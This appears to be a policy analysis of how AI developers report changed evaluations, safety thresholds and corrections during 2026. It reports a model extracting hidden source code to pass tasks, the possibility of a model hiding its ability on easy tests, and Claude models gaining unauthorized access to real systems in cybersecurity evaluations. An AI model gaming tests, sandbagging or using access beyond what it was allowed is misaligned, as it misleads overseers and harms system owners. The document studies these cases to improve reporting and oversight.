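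In one of METR's checks, the researcher pretended that Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this imaginary model was strictly better than the real one. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed the 50 percent line at a shorter task length. A developer that uses a fitted measure should publish the success rates behind it, or readers could mistake an improvement for a decline.

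The largest discrepancy came from a scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
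| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable because METR told readers that the test had not settled the question and what its conclusion relied on instead. Reporting only the 11.3-hour figure would have followed METR's usual rule but misled readers.

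*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent. This suggests that developers can rely on the trend more than on any single horizon estimate. However, the trend can also change with the choice of tasks, since METR's own change of tasks had shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

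Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible statistical method. He found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two revisions reported as "up 20 percent" may likewise differ greatly in importance.

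METR keeps the old results and a dated log of updates on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The log entry for 3 March mentions the correction but doesn't give its size. In August 2026, an answer further down the page still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 137 minutes, close to the old suite's estimate of 138, although the new suite's estimate was 214. Anyone who revises an estimate should also check the surrounding text for the old figure. Quoted estimates should include the version and date.

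### How Anthropic updated an earlier model's scores

The Mythos Preview card has a short section on updated scores for previous models. While testing the new model, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to a context of 200,000 tokens, even when they could handle a million. (The context is the text a model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or part of one.) Earlier test results could therefore have understated models' ability on long tasks. Anthropic reran the tests for Opus 4.6, put the new scores in its table and stated that the changes didn't affect its earlier determinations.

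Anthropic did the most important work here by finding an error that made an old result unreliable, repeating the test and reporting on the conclusion. But the section does not give the old scores, so readers can't tell whether the bug lowered Opus 4.6's scores a lot or hardly at all. The table contains six results for the model, including an average speedup of 34 times on a language-model training task and a pass rate of 65.83 percent on a compiler task. An extra column with the earlier values would have shown the size of the correction and made it much easier to believe the claim that the correction makes no difference.

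### What a report can still claim when its tests saturate

METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 in its January revision. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Replacing the tests is slow because somebody has to establish how long each new task takes a person. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

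How much saturation weakens a report depends on what the test was for. Anthropic used its suite of automated research tasks to rule out a danger. If a model failed the tasks, that was evidence of safety, but passing them was only weak evidence of danger, as with the company's quick biology tests. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, did so well that the suite no longer provided evidence that the model fell short of the dangerous level of capability. The company kept six of the tests in its table to compare models but said it had not used them for its decision.

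That is the right way to report a saturated test, with two reservations. First, the compiler task could still show further progress, since Mythos Preview passed 77.2 percent of its harder checks and the mark for 40 hours of human work is 90 percent. Second, Anthropic stopped reporting tests on which models had reached the maximum score, because those tests no longer distinguished between recent models. A one-line list of their names and last results would have taken little space. If a later model suddenly did badly on an easy test, that would be worth knowing, since the model might be hiding its ability.

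Once the tests could no longer rule out the danger, Anthropic relied mainly on a judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer. He concluded from talking to staff and observing their work that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement. It offered three kinds of supporting evidence. Later reports can build on this evidence only if the method behind each kind is described separately.

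The first was a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50 percent chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, one positive answer would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to 27 percent. The method had changed too. After the previous release, Anthropic had discussed the answers with participants, and the numbers had gone down. This time it skipped the discussion and wrote that it suspected the numbers would have fallen again. It should have published the answers from before and after the discussion the first time, then repeated the same procedure for this release.

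Anthropic also described particular failures. While trying to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated the same code to get a faster measurement by chance. Such examples show what the weaknesses look like but not how common they are, especially since Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's limits. They would be more useful if Anthropic gave the next model the same tasks and reported how many of the failures remained.

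The remaining evidence was a capability index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic reasoned that if its models' overall progress had not accelerated, AI could not be accelerating it. In April the index showed gains above the earlier trend, so this argument could no longer rule out that AI was accelerating progress. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes and wrote that it held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". In June it described Mythos 5's abilities as on the expected trendline. This is reassuring only if readers know which models the trendline includes, because a line that already includes the jump to Mythos Preview makes the next jump look ordinary.

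The choice of models has since affected the estimates again. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, successive reports put Anthropic's progress at no less than 1.5, then about 1.7, then about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the last rise came from adding internal models. The final figure is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives its interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and notes that different methods widen the range further. A developer that reports 1.7 and then 1.9 should recalculate the 1.7 with the new set of models, just as it would re-score an old model on a new test.

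OpenAI has turned to measuring its agents on real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. This measure is harder to saturate because researchers hand over more difficult work as the agents improve. But the mix of tasks can change without anyone deciding to change the test. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers assigned equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If monitoring grew to 70 percent of the total, the rate would rise to about 63 percent with no gain in ability. OpenAI could remove this effect by also reporting each month's results with the task mix held at its March proportions.

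Harder tests are still possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's next round of results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Because every model failed, the test has plenty of room to register progress, but it can't show which model is closest to succeeding. The results also depend on the judges, so a developer reporting on such a test should have the same people grade some old and new answers together, without knowing which model wrote them.

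### What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other standards and classes it as covering only part of what an evaluation report needs, with logs of individual runs and background information on the tests outside its scope. A developer that follows STREAM for its biology results therefore still needs its own record of which version of each test it ran and how often.

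Reuel and colleagues designed their own standard to connect those records. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a tool that brings published results together. It links each score to a particular test, subset and scoring rule, so that two results called "MATH" don't count as the same measurement when they cover different questions. It also matches the different names people use for the same model. Another field records whether a model or test is maintained, deprecated or replaced by a newer version. Filling in this field is voluntary, but it is the obvious place for a developer to report that it has replaced a test.

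The tool is less help with unreported runs. The underlying framework covers pilot runs, run logs and differences between runs, but the tool leaves pilots and commitments made before testing to separate mechanisms such as preregistration, in which testers publish their plan in advance. Reuel and colleagues left these out to avoid asking for information that usually has no public record. The gap matters because a developer could run a test five times and publish only the best result. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 55 percent, the best of five independent runs would average about 61 percent. A developer should therefore state how many full runs it made, how many it excluded and why, and which one it had planned to report.

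Current practice falls far short of both standards. Reuel and colleagues applied their tool to about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt or the sampling settings. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties gave 16.6 percent of these details and the developers gave none. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5 percent tolerance in about half of cases. Most of these results come from ordinary benchmarks rather than tests for dangerous abilities, but without the missing details a reader can't tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or a different method.

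## Reporting a change in thresholds or in the safety framework

In the worked example on changed tests, model A scored 55 percent after the developer gave it a search tool, above the threshold of 50 percent. If the developer now raises the threshold to 60 percent, model A is below it again, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

Re-scoring a model doesn't help readers assess a change in thresholds, because the score stays the same. They have to compare the old and new policy texts. Most thresholds for severe risks are sentences rather than numbers, so the only difference may be one verb. Setting a threshold also means deciding how much danger justifies the cost of more protection. The company that sets the threshold pays that cost, so it has a motive to set it high. But it may also have good reason to revise a threshold that it wrote years before any model came close to reaching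 it.

### One threshold in five versions

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and had revised it four times by July 2026. The earlier versions refer to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights, and ASL-4 security is meant to stop states from doing so.

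| Policy version | Operative words | What Anthropic had to do, or planned to do, once a model reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | "independently conduct complex AI research tasks typically requiring human expertise" | Raise security, potentially to ASL-4 or higher, and give additional safety assurances |
| 2.1, March 2025, lower level | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Have ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced misalignment risks to acceptable levels |
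| 2.1, March 2025, upper level | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Have at least ASL-4 security and probably a similar written case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Carry out its own plans for security research, logging and alignment assessments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "observe or expect double the rate of progress", compared with progress without significant help from AI | The same plans |
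| 3.4, July 2026 | The same doubling, compared also with "the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without such help | The same plans |

The original 2023 policy set its autonomy threshold by a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt. In October 2024, Anthropic made this a checkpoint that calls for more testing, because it no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it had first considered. It added a threshold for automated research because such research could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate them. According to *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), all of Anthropic's models were under ASL-2 and evaluations showed they were sufficiently far from the thresholds. The change therefore probably reclassified none of them.

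In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold in two to clarify which abilities would require more than ASL-3. A model that could do a junior researcher's job without greatly speeding up AI progress might have needed ASL-4 security before the split, but afterwards would need only ASL-3 and the written case. This was hypothetical, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still listed every model as ASL-2 in mid-May.

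The February 2026 revision was much closer to an actual decision about a model. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). If Anthropic's assessment was right, removing the threshold did not change Opus 4.6's classification.

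Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under version 3.0, a model reaches the threshold only when Anthropic determines that it has. The same ambiguous evidence could therefore require Anthropic to treat a threshold as reached under version 2.2 but not under version 3.0. In April, one of the 18 staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, which might well have been enough to stop Anthropic from ruling out the old threshold. Little was lost in practice, though, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 safeguards in force and was publishing sabotage reports that covered much of what the written case required under the old threshold would have.

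Anthropic revised the threshold again on 2 April because readers had pointed out an ambiguity. "Two years of progress in one" could refer to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies capabilities and gives an example. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily produce that gain.

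Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could depend on which reading is used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These informal self-reports are probably too high, but even if they were six times too high, productivity would still have doubled. Anthropic would therefore almost certainly have crossed the threshold by autumn on the productivity reading, but METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate leaves this uncertain on the capabilities reading.

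The July revision added a second baseline, the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that rate was 10 points a year on some index. The easy gains have since run out, so progress would now be 6 points a year without AI, but with AI it is 12. Under version 3.1, the company would compare 12 only with 6 and find a doubling. Under version 3.4, it must also compare 12 with 10, which is not a doubling.

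Anthropic explains that in such a case AI may only be offsetting a slowdown, so the trend might continue without accelerating. The change fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic also changed a condition to require more confidence. The old condition was that continued progress "could lead" to even greater acceleration, and the new one is that it "seems likely to lead" to it.

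The July revision took effect a week before 15 July, the apparent coverage date of the August risk report. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. Zinner adds that METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With a figure that close to two, the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold counts as crossed, so readers need the estimate under each baseline.

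### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold. According to Zinner, it did so in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus and based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had written that it did not think this model met the threshold, although it was uncertain.

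The two statements are compatible because of the words "observe or expect", which Anthropic added in April. The threshold in version 3.0 covered what "a model could" do, so an expectation about later models would probably not have counted. The April revision therefore made the threshold easier to cross in this respect, and Anthropic later crossed it. Others had concluded slightly earlier that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes one of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought so after reading her colleagues' report on the company.

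Zinner found no separate notice in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so people following the company's safety documents could easily have missed the announcement. The company did promise further reports on the implications.

The consequences of crossing the threshold had also changed. The 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic committed not to train or deploy such a model without the required safeguards. Version 3.4 recommends that the whole industry protect against the strongest plausible attackers, including some states, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. Its own plan consists of ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, alignment assessments, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and externally reviewed reports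 on all of these. A reader who knows only that Anthropic has reached the threshold may assume that the stricter 2025 requirements still apply.

### The May 2026 change to the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic raised the capability required to reach its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but lowered the damage required. Until May 2026, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors" obtain and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. A model now has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such weapons. A well-funded team could then use it to design and deploy a weapon for which it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Replacing a specialist is harder than helping a team, but Anthropic now also counts weapons with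 consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19.

A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on a civilisation-threatening weapon, but cannot replace a specialist the team lacks, would cross only the old threshold. A model that could replace the specialist for a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 would cross only the new one.

In February, Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help well-resourced actors with novel weapons, so that model was below the old threshold and almost certainly below the new one. Claude Mythos 5 is a more important case because Anthropic released it in June, within weeks of the change on 26 May. Readers would need Mythos 5's classification under both wordings of the threshold to judge whether the change affected its release.

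The new wording also makes later reports easier to compare, because every model's help is measured against the same baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### What the changelog does and does not record

Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog. This deadline is stricter than SB 53's, which allows 30 days. The changelog entries vary greatly in quality.

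The entry for version 3.4 is the most detailed of 2026. It lists five numbered changes, most of them with a reason. Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", describes the case that caused the difficulty, and explains how it would now classify that case and why. Another item discloses that Anthropic no longer has to share the fully unredacted risk report with everyone who has regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. But even this entry doesn't quote the old wording or mention the change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead".

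The entry for version 3.3 gives one clause to the redefinition of the novel-weapons threshold. The stated purpose is "to better track the threat model of concern", which would suit almost any redefinition. Readers can't tell from this that one part of the threshold rose and the other fell. The entry also mentions "minor terminology changes", which probably include the new name for the sabotage threat. Anthropic had also narrowed what that threat covers by August, so the new name may reflect more than a change in terminology.

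The February 2026 rewrite is the largest revision so far, but it has one of the least useful change records. The changelog only calls the update comprehensive and links to Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The announcement explains the company's general reasoning candidly and at length, but it doesn't list what the rewrite removed. It doesn't mention that the policy dropped the entry-level research threshold, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber operations. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability that required investigation and might require stronger safeguards.

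The May 2025 entry explains a change clearly but omits important context. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The changelog gives the old and new scope and two reasons for the change. First, the company's main worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to result from a widely shared way around the filters than from theft. Second, it thought so few employees were capable of stealing a model that they would not affect the risk much.

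These reasons are plausible but not conclusive, because a single insider who leaked the weights could also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. The entry also doesn't mention that Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before it had to meet it. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month. On its updates page, it called the change a "minor revision, amending a footnote". It should have stated whether its security would have met the previous standard, so that readers could tell whether the change made little difference to the launch or was far from minor.

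Another problem is that two records of the same change can differ. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic disclosed that it had dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The note on its updates page mentions a new commitment to review thresholds but not the one it dropped. A redline, a copy with every addition and deletion marked, would have exposed the omission. By May 2026, the page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.1 or 3.0.

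Anthropic already records changes to its safety roadmap in a better way, and could archive its thresholds similarly. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original text of each goal that the company completes or meaningfully changes. For example, one goal was to build a method that finds ways around Anthropic's filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The archive includes the goal's text as set in February 2026, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the completion date of 6 October 2026, so readers can compare the result with the promise without searching for an old PDF.

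The August risk report also has an introductory section on policy changes since the last report, with separate headings for the two revised thresholds. This helps because people who read the ratings are much more likely to see a change there than in a changelog at the end of another document.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. It reduced four levels of risk to two, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion under the old framework, but an equally persuasive model would get no persuasion rating under the new one. OpenAI explained that it would handle persuasion through other means, including its usage rules and its specification of how models should behave. Readers can still no longer use the framework's ratings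 to compare the persuasion risk of new models with that of earlier ones.

The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Anthropic used a similar argument about competitors ten months later. Public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders might not otherwise notice that a company had relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival.

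After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety framework. An incident is a good reason for a rewrite, but readers still need to see how OpenAI's existing models would fare under the old and new rules.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The change came in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it had first published in May 2024 and revised in February 2025. Google DeepMind justified the addition with its own research on how AI models manipulate people. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities. Adding a threshold, like dropping one, can make reports harder to compare with earlier ones. If the first report under new rules contains a manipulation warning, the danger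 may be new, or the company may not have looked for it before. The company should therefore also assess an older model against the new threshold.

### Whether companies move thresholds to suit themselves

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it had to meet it, dropped the entry-level threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out, and redefined the novel-weapons threshold shortly before releasing Mythos 5. This timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic released a major model about every two months in the first half of 2026, so almost any revision would have fallen close to a release. The direction of the changes is better evidence, and it is mixed. Removing the entry-level threshold and adding a second baseline made crossing harder, while counting expected progress and lowering the damage required from a novel weapon made it easier. Anthropic also declared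 its research threshold met four months after the last revision, which it probably would not have done if it were determined never to cross it.

By then, however, crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to less, so the dispute over the commitment to pause matters more than the one over wording. In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with company plans, recommendations for the industry and promises to delay in some competitive situations. For example, if Anthropic has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi lists, describes this as abandoning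 unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei replied to Calvin's wider criticism with a list of costly decisions that included delaying a Mythos model.

One defence is that the commitment was never absolute. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The post also concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A revision clause permits a change, but it doesn't justify advertising a commitment in much firmer terms than the fine print.

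Anthropic defends the change by saying that it had specified the early thresholds badly and could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cites a RAND report which found that its highest security level, aimed at the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. Williams and Freund broadly accept the argument. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

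This is a good argument for removing requirements that one company can't meet, but a weak one for removing the entry-level research threshold, because Anthropic could meet that threshold's requirements and largely had. Ambiguity is not a sufficient reason either, since version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold in doubtful cases. Anthropic could have kept the lower threshold and changed only the requirements for the higher one.

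Later events offer some support to both sides. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones. It had also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic therefore still slows down without a binding rule. But the lack of one also left it free to choose 14 days, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 in the post describing the wait.

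### What to publish with a changed threshold

A developer should publish six things whenever it changes a threshold. The right-hand column applies them to the entry-level research threshold that Anthropic removed in February 2026.

| What to publish | Entry for the removed threshold |
|---|---|
| Old and new text side by side, including anything deleted | Removed: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Kept in a new form: the threshold for doubling the pace of progress |
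| The problem and why a smaller change would not solve it | General reasons only: ambiguous thresholds and requirements that one company cannot meet alone |
| Whether each part is now easier or harder to reach | Harder, because only the higher threshold remains |
| Models in testing or awaiting release at the time | Opus 4.6 assessed two weeks earlier; Mythos Preview followed in April |
| Each current model's class under both versions | Opus 4.6: not reached under either. Mythos Preview, when it came: doubtful under the old version, not reached under the new |
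| What reaching the threshold required before and after | Before: ASL-3 security and a written case on misalignment. After: nothing specific to this level, although ASL-3 protections and risk reports continue |

Developers may object to the fourth row because it reveals unreleased models. But they don't have to name a model, only disclose that one was in testing when the company made the decision and how the change affected that model. If that is still too sensitive, they can add the information to the next risk report, after the model's release.

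The developer should also keep applying the old threshold to any model whose testing began before the change, unless it can explain why the old threshold was plainly wrong. Changing the threshold then gives the developer no advantage on a pending release, and critics have less reason to suspect that it sought one. For the invented developer, the notice could read: "On 3 October we raised our threshold from 50 to 60 percent because, in trials, models scoring below 60 percent gave novices no measurable help. Model A, at 55 percent, was over the old threshold and is under the new one. Model B, at 70 percent, is over both. A model we were already testing scored 58 percent, and we will release it with the stronger safeguards the old threshold required."

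## Reporting new risks and correcting earlier findings

A developer decides when to change a test or a threshold, so it can prepare the explanation in advance. It has much less control over what it discovers about its models and safeguards. A discovery may come months after the problem began and may show that a published rating was wrong. The developer then has to tell readers whether the danger has grown or was there all along.

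### Four events that need different wording

If the invented developer writes that its biological risk "is now low, up from very low", any of four events could be the reason.

| Event | Has the danger changed? | What to do with the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| The developer starts to assess a new threat | Not necessarily, since nobody had looked before | Leave it, but assess older models for the new threat too |
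| A known risk has grown | Yes | Leave it, because it was right at the time |
| A safeguard turns out not to have worked | The danger was greater than reported for as long as the failure lasted | Restate it in every report from that period |
| The earlier report contains an error | No | Restate it, giving the old and new values |

The developer should describe each event in words that fit only that event. "Model B helps novices more than model A did" describes a risk that has grown. "Our filter was off for one group of users from March to June" describes a failed safeguard. "We reported 40 percent, but the correct score was 46" describes an error.

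Calling a risk "new" can mislead readers if an earlier report already covered it. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the general release of Fable 5 brought "new pathways from which harm could arise". The card added two pathways, sabotage of research at other AI developers and sabotage of decisions in major governments, but both had already appeared in the February risk report. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, left out pathways involving use outside Anthropic because few customers had access to that model. The two pathways were therefore new only compared with the April report. A clearer sentence would have been: "Two pathways that we left out in April apply again, because anyone can use Fable 5."

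### Eleven months without biological filters

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a failed safeguard and a wrong rating together. The safeguard, a set of biological classifiers, did not run on contractors' 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

The Next Web reports that the gap stayed hidden because a flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use switched off both blocking and logging, so the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic therefore couldn't treat the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. A developer could catch this kind of failure by regularly sending harmful test prompts through every route to its models and checking that the filters block and log each one.

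Outside vendors vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors" (CB-1 is its label for the threat from known types of weapon). The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic says in a footnote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with a vendor, such as a red-teaming role, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

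To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with potentially both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

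The review is good evidence about the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence about the 378 from red-teaming, because only 30 of those were read. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. A careful attacker would also have hidden among the red-teaming transcripts, since red-teamers make harmful requests as part of their job. Reading the other 348 would probably have taken a few people a few days. The counts also don't show how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic could estimate this by mixing known harmful transcripts into the traffic and counting how many the model flags.

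Anthropic found no misuse, but it raised its published rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It explains that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A risk rating covers what could have happened, so the higher rating is consistent with finding no misuse.

The restatement also means that the rating for known weapons did not rise between the February and August reports. ai.rud.is counts known weapons among the two threats that moved up in August, neither of them above "low", but that count uses the original February rating.

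Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating, and the correction got much less attention. ai.rud.is calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and The Next Web found it in the fourth section of a 186-page report. A developer should put a corrected rating in the summary, with the old and new values side by side. It should also add a notice to the front of the original report, because people will keep downloading it.

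Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". If so, it should be less confident in every rating that depends on a filter or monitor running as intended. An outside reviewer who works only from the report has little chance of finding a failure that the company itself has not noticed. This limit applied to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who say they based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document.

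In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential that lets software use a model) and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was accessible without biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or reached customer data. Still, the two failures suggest that the company had given these platforms too little attention.

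### Why the misalignment rating rose

In August Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It added that its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Anthropic had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal documents and messages, and the model wrote that senior people had argued for and against the change.

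Developers can reasonably raise a risk rating after unexpected incidents, even if no one has found a flaw in the argument for the old rating, because the incidents are a reason to trust that argument less. But readers also need to know which part of the argument has become less certain and what evidence would justify lowering the rating again.

It also isn't clear that this risk had grown. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth case from January 2026. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which Anthropic mainly based its sabotage rating in the February report. When Anthropic rated that risk "very low but not negligible", it did not know that this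 incident had already happened.

The January case might not have changed the February rating. In all four cases, the evaluation's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. When a model attacks what it believes is a practice target, that is weaker evidence about its aims than an attack on a target it knows is real. This explanation does not cover the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

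Anthropic should state in its next risk report whether it would have rated sabotage differently in February if it had known about the January case. If so, part of the rise in August was a correction to the February rating.

### Correcting an incomplete search

Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of evaluations in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August, while gathering material to share with METR, and they included the fourth case.

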